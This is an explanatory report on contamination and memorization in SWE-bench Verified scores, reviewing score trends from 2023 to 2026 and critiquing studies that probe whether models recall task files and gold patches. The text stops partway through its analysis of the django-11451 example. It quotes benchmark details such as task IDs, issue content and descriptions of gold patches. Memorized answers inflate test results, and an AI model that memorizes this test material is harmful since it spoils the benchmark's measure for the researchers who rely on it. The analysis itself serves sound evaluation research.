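# Contamination and memorization in SWE-bench scores, and how much of the yearly improvement they could explain

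## The benchmark, its rising scores and the ways answers can reach a model

SWE-bench tests whether AI models can repair real software. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it from 2,294 problems that people had reported in 12 popular Python projects, and asked language models to change each project's code to fix them. A model's resolve rate is the share of tasks for which its change passes all the project's tests. In October 2023 the best model resolved 1.96% of tasks. By September 2026 the best published rate was 97%, on a smaller and cleaner set of tasks.

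The problems come from GitHub, a website where open-source developers publish their code, including their repairs. Companies train language models on large amounts of public text and code, so a model may have been trained on a repair before being tested on the problem. Contamination is the presence of a test task or its solution in a model's training data. It could make a given score too high, but that would not show that it also exaggerates the improvement from one year to the next.

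### How a task is built and scored

A person who finds a bug in a GitHub project opens an issue, a page that describes the bug. Someone with a fix submits a pull request, a proposed change to the project's repository (its files and their recorded history). If the maintainers accept the change, they merge it into the repository.

Jimenez and colleagues collected 93,139 pull requests from the 12 repositories. They kept the 11,407 that maintainers had merged and that both resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. For each one, they installed the repository as it stood just before the pull request, added the new tests and ran them, then applied the rest of the change and ran the tests again. They kept a pull request only if everything installed and at least one test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks, 850 of them from Django, a framework for building websites.

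Each task has two groups of tests and a gold patch, the original code change by the project's developers that closed the issue. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the gold patch is applied. Regression tests pass both before and after the patch is applied, and show whether a change has broken something else.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives a simple example from SymPy, a library for symbolic algebra. The issue reports that the function kernS crashes on the text "(2*x)/(x-1)" because the code uses a variable before giving it a value. The fail-to-pass test calls the function on the same text and checks the expression it returns.

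The model receives the issue text and the repository as it was before the fix, but not the gold patch or the tests. The average issue is 195 words long and the average repository has about 438,000 lines of code, so much of the work is finding the code to change. The median gold patch changes about 15 lines in a single function. Jimenez and colleagues excluded comments written after the pull request's first commit, to keep discussion of the solution out of the task.

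The model's answer is its own patch, which need not resemble the gold patch. The scoring program applies the model's patch and runs both groups of tests. If any test fails, the task counts as unresolved. But METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review patches that had passed, and reported that many would not be merged.

### SWE-bench Verified

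OpenAI used SWE-bench to track how well its models could work on their own, and found that some tasks were nearly impossible for reasons unrelated to skill. For example, an issue could leave out something the tests required. In 2024 the company had 93 Python developers review 1,699 randomly chosen problems. Three developers separately graded each problem from 0 to 3 on how underspecified the issue was and how likely the fail-to-pass tests were to reject a valid solution. OpenAI took the worst of the three grades and discarded every problem with a 2 or a 3, along with problems that had other major faults.

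This removed 68.3% of the problems. Reviewers had flagged the issue text in 38.3% of cases and the tests in 61.1%, with some overlap. About 540 problems remained. OpenAI kept as many as it could of those that would take a developer more than an hour, and drew the rest at random to reach 500. It published the result in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified.

Most tasks in the set are quick fixes. Reviewers estimated that 196 of the 500 take less than 15 minutes and only 45 take more than an hour. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) found that the gold patches for the quickest group change five lines on average, that nearly half the tasks come from Django, and that half the issues date from 2020 or earlier. Short changes to a well-known project are especially easy for a model to memorize when they have been public for years.

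The reviewers checked that the issues were clear and the tests fair, but not whether a model could have seen the answers. That would have been hard to screen for, since every answer was public. OpenAI acknowledged in the same announcement that models trained on internet text were likely to be contaminated on the tasks.

### The scores from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's Claude 2 achieved the 1.96% score of October 2023. It could not explore the repository. A keyword search chose the files it was shown, and it wrote a patch in one attempt. At one of the context sizes that Jimenez and colleagues tried, the search found none of the files that needed editing in almost half the tasks. When they gave Claude 2 exactly the files that the gold patch edits, its resolve rate rose to 4.8%.

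By August 2024 models worked inside scaffolds, software that lets a model search files, make edits and often run commands. OpenAI's GPT-4o resolved 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified in a scaffold called Agentless. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported a best score of 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months before, and said progress had slowed.

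Scores later rose faster. The AI product directory There's AI For That lists 87.6% for Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026 on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, a weak source that repeats developers' own figures. The newest results come from Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard, where Claude Opus 5 ranked first on September 1, 2026, with 97.00%.

| Date | Model | Task set | Software around the model | Resolve rate | Source |
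|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Claude 2 | Full set | Keyword search, one attempt | 1.96% | Jimenez and colleagues |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | Full set | Agentless | 16% | OpenAI |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | Verified | Agentless | 33.2% | OpenAI |
| About August 2025 | Best published | Verified | Varies | 74.9% | OpenAI |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Verified | Developer's choice | 80.9% | There's An AI For That |
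| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Verified | Developer's choice | 87.6% | There's An AI For That |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Verified | mini-SWE-agent | 97.00% | Vals AI |

These figures are not directly comparable. The largest break is between the two rows for GPT-4o, whose score doubled when OpenAI changed the task set. Part of that jump may come from an easier mix of tasks, but OpenAI pointed out that scores also rose within each difficulty band, as one would expect from removing impossible tasks.

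Developers have also not all run the same 500 tasks, but this matters much less. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs the benchmark itself, reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that GPT-5's published score is based on 477 tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's on 489, while Epoch AI uses 484. It calculates that leaving out its 16 problem tasks could change a score by at most 3.2 percentage points. The difference for GPT-5 Mini was 0.1 points.

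Scaffolds matter much more. OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of 300 tasks, ranged from 2.7% with an early retrieval system to 28.3% with a later scaffold called CodeR. Brand and Denain report that Claude 3.7 scored 62.3% without its developer's custom scaffold and 70.2% with it, a difference of about eight points. In February 2026, Epoch AI rebuilt its scaffold and test environments and raised its token limits, and scores rose significantly for models that had not changed. The main leaderboard on the SWE-bench website mixes simple agents with systems that make several attempts and review them, so the site also keeps a separate comparison in which every model gets only a command line.

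Vals AI uses the command-line approach for most of its results, which are the closest to a consistent series. On its harness, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 76.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 scores 82.0%, each about five points below the developer's figure. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 69.0%, GPT 5.5 scores 82.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 96.2%. The gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol is 27 points, or 136 tasks, on the same benchmark with the same tool. Reviewers expected more than half of the extra tasks to take between 15 minutes and an hour. Better scaffolds cannot explain that gain, so it must come from the models, whether from skill or from what they retained in training.

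Few organisations still treat SWE-bench Verified scores as informative. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models because scores have saturated. OpenAI stopped reporting it in February 2026, citing contamination and tests that reject correct solutions. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor, but later estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken too. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) demands that every leaderboard publish its audit results and leakage checks, because SWE-bench Verified was retired only 18 months after its release.

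### How a fix gets into training data

The simplest route is through the repository itself. Once maintainers merge a gold patch, every later copy of the project contains the repaired code, unless someone has since rewritten it. A company that collects one of these copies also collects the fix. Although nothing in the file marks the fix as the answer to a test question, a model trained on the newer version of a function may reproduce it when given the older version and an issue report, because the newer version is the one it learned.

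Issue and pull-request pages show a reported problem next to the change that resolved it, often with the developers' discussion of the reasons for the change. A model trained on these pages can therefore learn which change resolved which problem, as well as the finished code. Brand and Denain point to public datasets that contain such pages, such as The Stack and SWE-Fixer, and consider it safe to assume that current models have trained on the codebases, their later changes and the issues.

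Release notes contain the answer in condensed form, because they list what changed in a new version of a project, often with the exact names of new functions and options. OpenAI describes a case in which GPT-5.2, working on a Django task, wrote in its reasoning that an option had probably been added around version 4.1. The hidden tests required that option, but the issue did not explicitly ask for it.

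Answers can also reach a model through the benchmark itself. Jimenez and colleagues published each task as a single record containing the issue, the gold patch and the tests, and they put complete copies of the repositories on GitHub under SWE-bench's name. People have since discussed the tasks widely and posted solutions. OpenAI now advises benchmark creators to password-protect their files, and developers to filter strictly for canary strings (marker text that identifies a file as test material).

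The last route is further training on issues and their fixes, which a developer can do after general training. Jimenez and colleagues did this on a small scale in 2023. They collected 19,000 pairs of issues and pull requests from 37 repositories, all outside the benchmark to avoid contamination, and trained two models, called SWE-Llama, on the pairs short enough to use. Such training has since grown. *SWE-Factory* (2025) lists SWE-Gym, with 2,438 Python tasks, and SWE-smith, with more than 50,000 tasks from 128 repositories. If a developer includes any of the 12 benchmark repositories, the model gets practice on a codebase it will be tested on, even if the developer has removed the test tasks.

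That practice may give a model only repository familiarity, meaning general knowledge of a project's names, layout and conventions. Memorization is the ability to reproduce specific training content, such as a file path or a patch, that the model could not work out from the prompt. Most working programmers would consider familiarity with Django a legitimate skill and recall of a particular Django patch cheating, but both raise the score, and experiments do not always distinguish between them.

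The date of a fix helps to some extent in judging whether it was in a model's training data. A model's training cutoff is the date after which its developer added nothing to that data, so a fix from before the cutoff may have been included. An exposed task is one whose fix was probably in the training data of the model being tested. A model can be trained on a patch and retain nothing usable from it, so exposure does not imply memorization.

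Solution leakage occurs at test time, when the answer, or a large part of it, is in what the model receives. The issue may include a fix suggested by the person who reported the bug, which Brand and Denain consider a normal feature of bug reports rather than a defect of the benchmark. An agent with a command line may also find the later fix in the repository's history or look it up online. Epoch AI prevents both by deleting all history after the date of the issue and blocking network access, but such measures cannot remove what a model learned in training.

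### A score can be too high while its trend is right

Inflation is the number of percentage points by which contamination or leakage raises a resolve rate, and it exaggerates the improvement between years only if it grows. Suppose a 2024 model would resolve 30% of the tasks without memorized fixes and a 2025 model would resolve 65%. If memorized fixes add ten points to each, the published scores are 40% and 75%. Both are too high, but the 35-point rise between them is accurate. If memorized fixes instead add five points to the first model's score and 15 to the second's, the published scores are 35% and 80%, and ten points of the 45-point rise come from memorization.

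There are reasons to expect that the advantage from contamination grew over time. Copies of SWE-bench became available for training only after the first score in the series, and the large collections of issue-fixing tasks came later still. Newer models also tend to have later training cutoffs, so their training data can include more of the discussion around each task. But for an issue that developers closed in 2019, the repaired code, the pull-request page and the release notes were all public well before Claude 2, so any advantage from them could have been present from the start.

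Inflation from memorization can also shrink as models become more capable. A memorized fix raises the score only on a task that the model would otherwise fail, and more capable models resolve more of the exposed tasks without one.

In February 2026, OpenAI wrote that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark during training. The evidence it published is mostly about exposure at one point in time. It probed three models from around the same time and found that each could reproduce details of some tasks. This is good evidence of contamination, but showing that contamination drives the improvement would require a comparison between older and newer models, which the probe did not include.

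### The first check, in 2023

Jimenez and colleagues looked for contamination in their original paper by comparing scores on tasks whose pull requests were created before 2023 with scores on later ones. They reasoned that a model which merely reproduced a later version of the repository should do worse on recent tasks. Claude 2 resolved 4.87% of the older tasks and 4.23% of the newer ones, and the larger SWE-Llama model resolved 3.98% and 3.85%. ChatGPT-3.5 and the smaller SWE-Llama model did better on the newer tasks, rising from 0.49% to 0.77% and from 2.95% to 3.46% respectively. Only GPT-4 showed a marked drop, from 1.96% to zero. A breakdown by calendar year showed no consistent pattern. Jimenez and colleagues concluded that models were unlikely to be solving tasks by reproducing later versions of the repository.

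This result, reassuring at the time, came from a weak test. Only 244 tasks in the yearly breakdown date from 2023, and Claude 2's drop of 0.64 points amounts to one or two of them. With so few successes, a true gap of two points, about 40% of Claude 2's score, could easily have been mistaken for chance. GPT-4's score of zero is equally weak evidence. To save money, the researchers ran GPT-4 on a quarter of the benchmark, which included 61 tasks from 2023. A model that resolves 2% of tasks would have about a 30% chance of resolving none of those 61.

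The comparison had two limits. Jimenez and colleagues used one dividing date for all five models, regardless of their training cutoffs, so models may have seen some of the "newer" tasks in training and not seen some of the "older" ones. They also gave every model the files that the gold patch edits, so a model that remembered only where a fix belonged would have gained no advantage.

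## Naming the file to be fixed without seeing the repository

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) tested whether models remember where a fix belongs, which the 2023 check could not detect. They gave ten models the text of an issue without the code and asked which file needed changing. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, where the average repository has about 760 Python files.

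Picking files at random would not produce a score of 76%. But a model can name the right file without having memorized the task if it has learned how the project's files are organized or if the issue gives enough clues.

### How the test works

The prompt contains the repository's name and the issue text. The model writes out its reasoning and then gives the path of one Python file, starting from the repository's top folder. It cannot list folders, search or open anything. The answer is correct only if it exactly matches the path of one of the files the gold patch changes.

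In one example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user reports that the class RidgeClassifierCV rejects the argument store_cv_values. The file to be fixed is sklearn/linear_model/ridge.py. A model may remember this from training, but a programmer who had never seen the repository could also make a good guess, because the user's code sample imports linear_model from sklearn and the class name begins with "Ridge".

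In 135 of the 500 Verified tasks (27%), the issue text names a file that the gold patch changes. Liang and colleagues therefore also report results for the other 365 tasks, where o3 names a correct file 71% of the time, Claude 4 Opus 67% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 51%. Copying a path from the issue thus accounts for only about five points of o3's 76%. The remaining issues still include names of classes and functions, which often resemble the names of the files that contain them.

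### Results on other sets of tasks

Outsiders cannot inspect the training data of these models, so Liang and colleagues compared accuracy on Verified with accuracy on five other sets:

- 200 random tasks from the full SWE-bench that are not in Verified
- 217 newer issues from the same repositories, all from after the collection of SWE-bench
- 245 issues from seven other popular repositories
- 39 tasks from RefactorBench, a set of handwritten instructions for restructuring Python code
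- 40 tasks from a version of SWE-bench for the programming language C#

The set sizes above come from the paper's later version. In the earlier version, from June 2025, the newer set had 344 issues from Django, SymPy and scikit-learn, and the outside set had 155 from the data-analysis library pandas and the machine-learning library PyTorch. The change made little difference to o3's accuracy, which was 59% on newer issues in both versions and rose from 52% to 55% on outside repositories.

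The June version gives these accuracies, in percent and without decimals. The last column is the difference between Verified and the newer issues.

| Model | Verified | Full set | Newer issues | Other repositories | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 62 | 66 | 47 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 59 | 44 | 43 | 16 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 62 | 59 | 48 | 43 | 14 |
| o3-mini | 68 | 61 | 52 | 41 | 16 |
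| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68 | 65 | 46 | 52 | 22 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63 | 57 | 43 | 38 | 20 |
| o3 | 76 | 69 | 59 | 52 | 17 |
| o4-mini | 67 | 61 | 50 | 45 | 17 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 71 | 67 | 55 | 47 | 16 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 73 | 71 | 56 | 53 | 17 |

The paper's abstract gives accuracy on outside repositories as "up to 53%". That matches the best result in June, from Claude 4 Opus, but the chart in the later version goes up to 56%. The abstract in the programme of an April 2026 software engineering conference, titled *The SWE Bench Illusion* (2026), still has 53%. The discrepancy is small and does not affect the argument.

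Accuracy was much lower on the last two sets. In June, o3 scored 43% on RefactorBench and 30% on the C# tasks. These results provide little evidence about memory, because each set has only about 40 tasks and a single answer moves the score by about 2.5 points. RefactorBench instructions also average 15 tokens (words or pieces of words), against 451 for a Verified issue, so they give a model far less information.

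### Memory of one task or familiarity with a project

Liang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of memorization. In instance-specific memorization, a model recalls a particular issue and its solution. In repository-bias memorization, a model knows some projects much better than others because they make up more of its training data. Liang and colleagues accept that such knowledge is useful, but argue that a benchmark drawn from the best-known projects will overstate how well a model does on other projects.

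The comparison sets are meant to separate memory of particular tasks from familiarity with the repositories. Familiarity with Django should help as much with a new Django issue as with an old one, so a drop in accuracy from Verified to newer issues in the same repositories points to memory of particular tasks. A further drop on other popular repositories points to familiarity. o3's accuracy falls 17 points on the newer issues and another four on the other repositories. The 17-point drop is too large to be chance, but the four-point drop could easily be chance, given that the two sets contain 217 and 245 issues.

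The reading that memory of particular tasks matters more than familiarity assumes that the old and new issues are otherwise alike, and they may not be. OpenAI's reviewers removed unclear issues from Verified, and a clear issue makes the right file easier to guess. The 200 tasks from the full set are a fairer comparison, because they include issues that the reviewers rejected or never saw. In the June results, o3 scored 69% on those tasks, so its drop to the newer issues is ten points rather than 17. The average drop across the ten models shrinks from 17 points to between 13 and 14.

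Some of the remaining drop could also have causes other than memorization. Projects add and move files, and a model cannot name a file that did not exist when its training data ended. Newer bugs in a mature project may also be in more obscure parts of the code. But the dividing date, like the one in the 2023 check, does not account for the models' training cutoffs. If some of the "newer" issues were in the training data, the comparison understates the effect of memorization.

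The outside repositories are a poor test of familiarity for a similar reason. In June, Liang and colleagues took the earliest issues they could find in pandas and PyTorch. These issues had been public for years, and any advantage from their age would raise the outside scores and hide part of the effect of familiarity. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 52% on them and 46% on newer issues from the SWE-bench repositories.

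### Little change between the 2024 and 2025 models

Liang and colleagues' results give little support to their claim that memorization may partly drive the performance gains on SWE-bench Verified. If memory of the tasks had driven the gains, the difference in accuracy between Verified and newer issues should be clearly larger for newer models. It averages 15 points for the three models from 2024 and 18 for the seven from 2025. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet, accuracy rose by 11 points on both Verified and the newer issues.

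The three-point change in the file-naming test could be due to chance, and it is much smaller than the rise of about 42 points in published resolve rates between August 2024 and August 2025. The test may miss some growth, since models with later cutoffs could have trained on more of the "newer" issues. It also covers only about a year and includes none of the models that later scored above 80%.

### Two Claude models, with and without a list of files

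Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, ran a similar test on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They showed the models no code and asked which files were most likely to contain the fix, first from the issue alone and then with a list of every file path in the repository.

Prathifkumar and colleagues compared Verified with 500 issues from five Python repositories, including Ansible, Apache Airflow and LangChain. The issues came from BeetleBox, a collection of bugs from many projects, and one of the researchers replaced any that were too vague. They also used two monthly sets from *SWE-rebench* (2025), a benchmark that keeps adding new tasks. Both sets come from after November 2024, which they give as the models' training cutoff.

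Each cell gives the percentage for Claude 3.5 and then for Claude 3.7.

| Task set | Issues | Issue only, at least one correct file | Issue only, every correct file | With file list, at least one | With file list, every file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 500 | 72.8 / 71.0 | 65.0 / 63.2 | 83.6 / 82.4 | 76.0 / 73.0 |
| BeetleBox | 500 | 43.0 / 44.6 | 12.2 / 12.0 | 68.6 / 59.8 | 21.0 / 17.6 |
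| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 109 | 34.9 / 38.5 | 17.4 / 19.3 | 87.2 / 81.7 | 43.1 / 44.0 |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 50 | 34.0 / 30.0 | 12.0 / 8.0 | 74.0 / 70.0 | 28.0 / 22.0 |

The paper's headline claims are that the models did three times better on Verified and were six times better at finding the edited files. Those ratios are misleading because they come from the columns that require every correct file, and finding every file is harder on the other sets. *RepoMirage* (2026) cites earlier work showing that more than 80% of Verified tasks need edits to only one file. The other sets must contain many more fixes that span several. With the file list, Claude 3.5 found at least one correct file for 87% of the January tasks but every file for only 43%, so at least 44% of those fixes involve more than one file. The same subtraction gives at least 48% for BeetleBox.

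The columns for at least one file are a better comparison. From the issue alone, Claude 3.5 named a correct file for 73% of the Verified tasks and 35% of the January tasks. That gap is still too large to be chance, even with only 109 issues.

The gap disappears when the models are given the file list. Claude 3.5 did slightly better on the January tasks than on Verified, and Claude 3.7 did about equally well on both. This contradicts the claim by Prathifkumar and colleagues that results on Verified are "always significantly better". It also suggests that the models had lacked only the file names for the January tasks, and could pick out the right file once they had them. On Verified they could already supply most of the names, as one would expect of a model that has learned the layout of Django and SymPy, whether or not it has memorized any fixes.

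This does not rule out memory of the tasks. Once the models have the list, they score close to the ceiling on both sets, which could hide a remaining advantage. Even with the list, they score 10 to 23 points lower on BeetleBox and the September tasks than on Verified. But BeetleBox's issues, like Verified's, were probably public before the models' cutoff, so exposure alone cannot explain why the models do so much worse on BeetleBox.

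Prathifkumar and colleagues argue that their results point to leaked tasks rather than general knowledge of open-source projects, because such knowledge should carry over to other popular repositories. This assumes models know all popular projects equally well, which Liang and colleagues doubt. Without newer issues from the SWE-bench repositories, the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. The description of the issue-only prompt also does not mention the repository's name. If the models were not given the name, they may sometimes have failed because they could not tell which project an issue was about.

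### Guessing is not impossible

Prathifkumar and colleagues found that models could name at least one correct file from the issue alone for 30% to 39% of the SWE-rebench tasks, although those tasks came after the training cutoff. This contradicts their own claim that the task is "logically impossible to solve" from so little information. Other researchers treat the same exercise as an ordinary method for finding code. *A Benchmark for Localizing Code and Non-Code Issues in Software Projects* (2025) includes a "closed-book" prompt for naming the places to edit from the problem description, and another that adds the directory tree.

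Models can also answer some questions about a project from general knowledge of it. *Code-QA-Bench* (2026) describes how SWE-QA-Pro, a set of questions about code repositories, was filtered to remove questions that models could answer without tools. The filtering showed that many questions in existing sets did not require opening the repository.

Epoch AI notes that the contamination risk makes it doubtful whether results carry over to private codebases. Familiarity with a repository raises the same doubt, since a model will not know the layout of a company's internal code.

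### A recall test on newer models

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested recall in more recent models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4-mini. Human experts split each Verified issue into pieces, from general to specific, and revealed them one round at a time. The model started with a few pieces and the task's ID, which contains the repository's name and the pull request number. After each round, the experts checked the model's answer against the hidden solution for correct details that the prompt had not yet revealed.

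For every model, they found what they considered clear evidence of leakage in more than 65% of tasks. In more than 18%, the model recalled specific content from the patch or the tests.

The 65% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. It includes tasks where the model recalled only a file or the name of a function or class, which familiarity or a good guess can supply. Recall of patch or test content is harder to explain that way. The models also had several rounds to produce a match. Most importantly, Chen and colleagues did not report the same test on fresh issues, so we can't tell how often their experts would have found "leakage" in tasks that no model could have seen.

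### What a remembered path is worth to an agent

An agent taking the actual benchmark can search the repository for the class or error message mentioned in the issue. Remembering the file's path therefore raises the resolve rate only if the agent would otherwise have worked on the wrong file and can write a correct fix in the right one.

*BLAgent* (2026) describes one such case, a Django issue asking that FilePathField accept a function as its path. A repair program fixed the problem only after a more precise search gave it the right file. That file is called `__init__.py`, a name Python projects use in almost every folder, so the issue gives no clue to it. To name the file, a model would have to know where Django keeps its field classes, as many Django developers do.

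Claude 3.5 found a correct file for 87% of the January SWE-rebench tasks with only a list of paths to work from. If it had remembered the right file for all of the remaining 13% and then fixed every one of those bugs, its resolve rate would have risen by 13 points. The true effect is probably much smaller, because the model would remember only some of those paths, many of its fixes would still fail, and an agent that can search the code should miss fewer files.

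Agents seem to go almost straight to the right place. *RepoMirage* found that GPT-5 looked at only one file in 53.8% of the Verified tasks it resolved, and at no more than three in 88.0%. DeepSeek-V3.2 looked at no more than three files in 55.7% of the tasks it resolved. This could mean that GPT-5 had memorized where to look, but a good keyword search followed by a small fix would produce similar counts. The counts also leave out cases where an agent searched widely and failed, because they cover only resolved tasks.

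Remembering a file's path would matter more if the model also remembered the code that belongs in the file. Liang and colleagues tested separately whether models remember code by removing functions and asking models to write them again.

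## Reproducing the fix from memory

A model that has memorized the fix has a much bigger advantage than one that has memorized only which file to edit, because it can skip diagnosing the bug as well as searching for it. Four research projects have tested for this kind of memorization, and all found signs of it. Their results are much less clear on how common it is and whether models rely on it when solving benchmark tasks.

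### Rewriting deleted functions

Liang and colleagues took the pre-fix version of each file that a gold patch edits and deleted every function the patch changes. They gave a model the rest of the file, the issue text, the repository's name and the names of the missing functions, and asked it to write those functions in full. The model had one attempt and could not open any other file.

A good programmer could write a fair part of the missing function from the issue and the rest of the file. The issue describes what the code should do, and the file may contain calls to the function or similar functions to imitate. Liang and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that a model can't work out the right code from so little, so a close match must come from memory.

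They scored the answers by 5-gram overlap. A 5-gram is a run of five consecutive tokens, and the overlap is the share of the model's 5-grams that also appear in the developers' fixed version:

5-gram overlap = (matching 5-grams ÷ all 5-grams the model wrote) × 100

A run that the model repeats counts only as often as it occurs in the developers' code.

Suppose the developers wrote `if username is None or password is None: return` and the model writes `if username is None or not password: return`. If each word is a token and the colon is ignored, the model's line has eight tokens and four 5-grams. Only one of these, "if username is None or", also appears in the developers' line, so the overlap is 25%, although the two lines do almost the same thing. A wrong fix that reuses the developers' wording can score higher than a correct fix worded differently.

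The results, in percent, cover the same sets of tasks as the file-naming test:

| Model | Verified | Full set | Newer issues | Other repositories | C# |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15.0 | 14.1 | 9.8 | 7.4 | 14.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.5 | 16.4 | 11.1 | 9.2 | 12.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 27.6 | 26.2 | 16.5 | 11.7 | 15.0 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 34.9 | 28.7 | 18.2 | 13.9 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 13.9 | 10.6 | 8.0 | 7.1 | 11.0 |
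| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 12.7 | 10.8 | 7.7 | 6.6 | 11.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.3 | 7.9 | 6.1 | 6.0 | 11.5 |
| o3-mini | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 9.8 |

Claude 4 Opus has the highest overlap, at 34.9% on Verified and 18.2% on newer issues from the same repositories. All eight models score higher on Verified than on the newer issues. Skill at writing Python should help on both sets, so the gap is some evidence of memorization.

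Overlap with the developers' solution can come from skill as well as memorization. Liang and colleagues concede that any working solution will share some text with the developers' version. If the newer issues are harder, models will solve fewer of them and match less of the code, whether or not they have memorized anything. Overlap also varies with the kind of code. In the C# column, GPT-4.1 and o3-mini match more of the developers' code than they do in Verified. Liang and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have trained on more C# code, but C# may also just have more standard phrasing for a model to match.

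Most of the matching text is also not part of the fix. A typical gold patch changes a few lines of a function and leaves the rest alone, so a model that knows the old function well will match most of the new one. To separate knowledge of the fix from knowledge of the old function, Liang and colleagues compared each answer with both versions. On Verified, the Claude models' functions were between 2.7 and 6.2 points closer to the fixed version than to the buggy one. Claude 4 Opus had the largest difference, but its functions still had an overlap of nearly 29% with the buggy version.

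Even a model that recited the fixed function perfectly would also match most of the buggy one, so six points is a larger difference than it may sound. The newer issues provide stronger evidence, because there six of the eight models wrote functions closer to the buggy version. Reasoning toward a fix should not produce that result, but remembering the repository could, since the buggy version was probably still current when the training data was collected. This suggests that models reproduce whichever version they trained on, which for most Verified tasks is the fixed one.

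The table gives mixed evidence on whether memorization has grown. The gap in overlap between Verified and newer issues widened from about 5 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 11 for Claude 4 Sonnet. But overlap rose on both sets, by 84% on Verified and 68% on the newer issues, so most of the rise is not specific to the older tasks. For OpenAI's models, the gap narrowed from about 6 points for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, to about 2 for GPT-4.1, released almost a year later.

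### Continuing the code up to the fix

Liang and colleagues also ran a prefix-completion test, on Verified only. They gave a model the lines of code just before each place the gold patch changes, without the issue, and asked it to continue. They compared the continuation with the developers' fixed code, for as many lines as the patch changes there. They counted a task as compromised if the two matched exactly in at least one place.

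Asking a model to reproduce a fix without showing it the issue is a cleaner test of memorization than asking it to rewrite functions. The model has no indication that anything is wrong with the code, so skill at diagnosing bugs can't help it.

| Model, from most matches to fewest | Share of tasks with an exact match |
|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 31.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 21.4% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 18.4% |
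| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 18.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 12.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.1% |
| o3-mini | 11.7% |

Claude 4 Opus produced an exact match in about 158 of the 500 tasks, but it may not have memorized all 158 fixes. A patch may change only one line at a given place, and some lines are easy to predict from the code above them, such as one more import in a list of imports. One such match is enough to count the whole task. Running the test on fixes newer than the models' training data would show how many matches are guesses, but Liang and colleagues report no such comparison.

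The rise from 12.1% to 31.6% in under a year is the most direct published sign that memorization of SWE-bench code has grown. Part of the rise comes from comparing models of different sizes, since Anthropic sells Opus as its larger model and larger models tend to memorize more. Liang and colleagues link the increase to model capacity. From one Sonnet model to another, the rise is 9.3 points, or about 46 tasks.

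If memory had turned all 46 of those tasks from failures into successes, it would have added nine points to Claude 4 Sonnet's resolve rate. The real gain from these matches is probably much smaller, because a better model would have resolved many of the same tasks anyway, and because one remembered line is often not the whole fix. But the test misses fixes that a model remembers in substance but not word for word.

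OpenAI's models stayed near 18% from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1, and o3-mini was lower. Neither this test nor the file-naming test includes the later models that scored above 80% on SWE-bench.

### GPT-5 questions three other models

In a probe published in February 2026, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 had the task's ID, the issue text, the gold patch and the tests. Over 15 turns, it could change its instructions and questions, and even write the first words of the other model's answer, to draw out anything that model had memorized.

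After each turn, another model judged how much new information about the task had appeared and rated the contamination from "none" to "strong". For the strong cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away. OpenAI's staff then reviewed by hand the three examples the company published, one for each model. These examples differ a lot in how strong their evidence is.

#### GPT-5.2 and the missing username

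The task django-11451 concerns the function that checks a username and password when someone logs in to a Django site. The function looked up the user in the database even when it had no username. GPT-5 gave GPT-5.2 the task's ID and the second half of the issue's title, and asked for the full title and the code change. GPT-5.2 completed the title, named the right file and function, and wrote a patch that OpenAI says was the exact gold patch.

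It was not. The new line is the same in both patches, but it is in a different place. With the gold patch, the function works in this order:

1. If there is no username, look for one under whatever field the site uses for logins.
2. If the username or password is still missing, stop.
3. Look up the user in the database.

GPT-5.2 put step 2 before step 1. Some Django sites have people log in with an email address, so their code passes an email and a password but no username. The gold patch reads the email in step 1 and continues. GPT-5.2's version stops before reading the email, so those users can't log in.

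That mistake would probably have made it fail the task. Django's tests included an email login as early as version 1.5. In *test fails in git stable/1.5.x branch*, van der Linde quotes a test that supplies only an email and a password.

GPT-5.2's patch, which it described as "approximate, from memory", has a line inside the function that the gold patch does not have there. This also weakens the example as evidence of memorization, because a model reciting the gold patch would have put the line where the developers did. GPT-5.2's version looks more like a reconstruction from general knowledge of Django. GPT-5.2 may still have remembered something, since it added a check for a missing password that the hint did not mention. But that check is a natural addition, and Django experts could guess the function from the hint.

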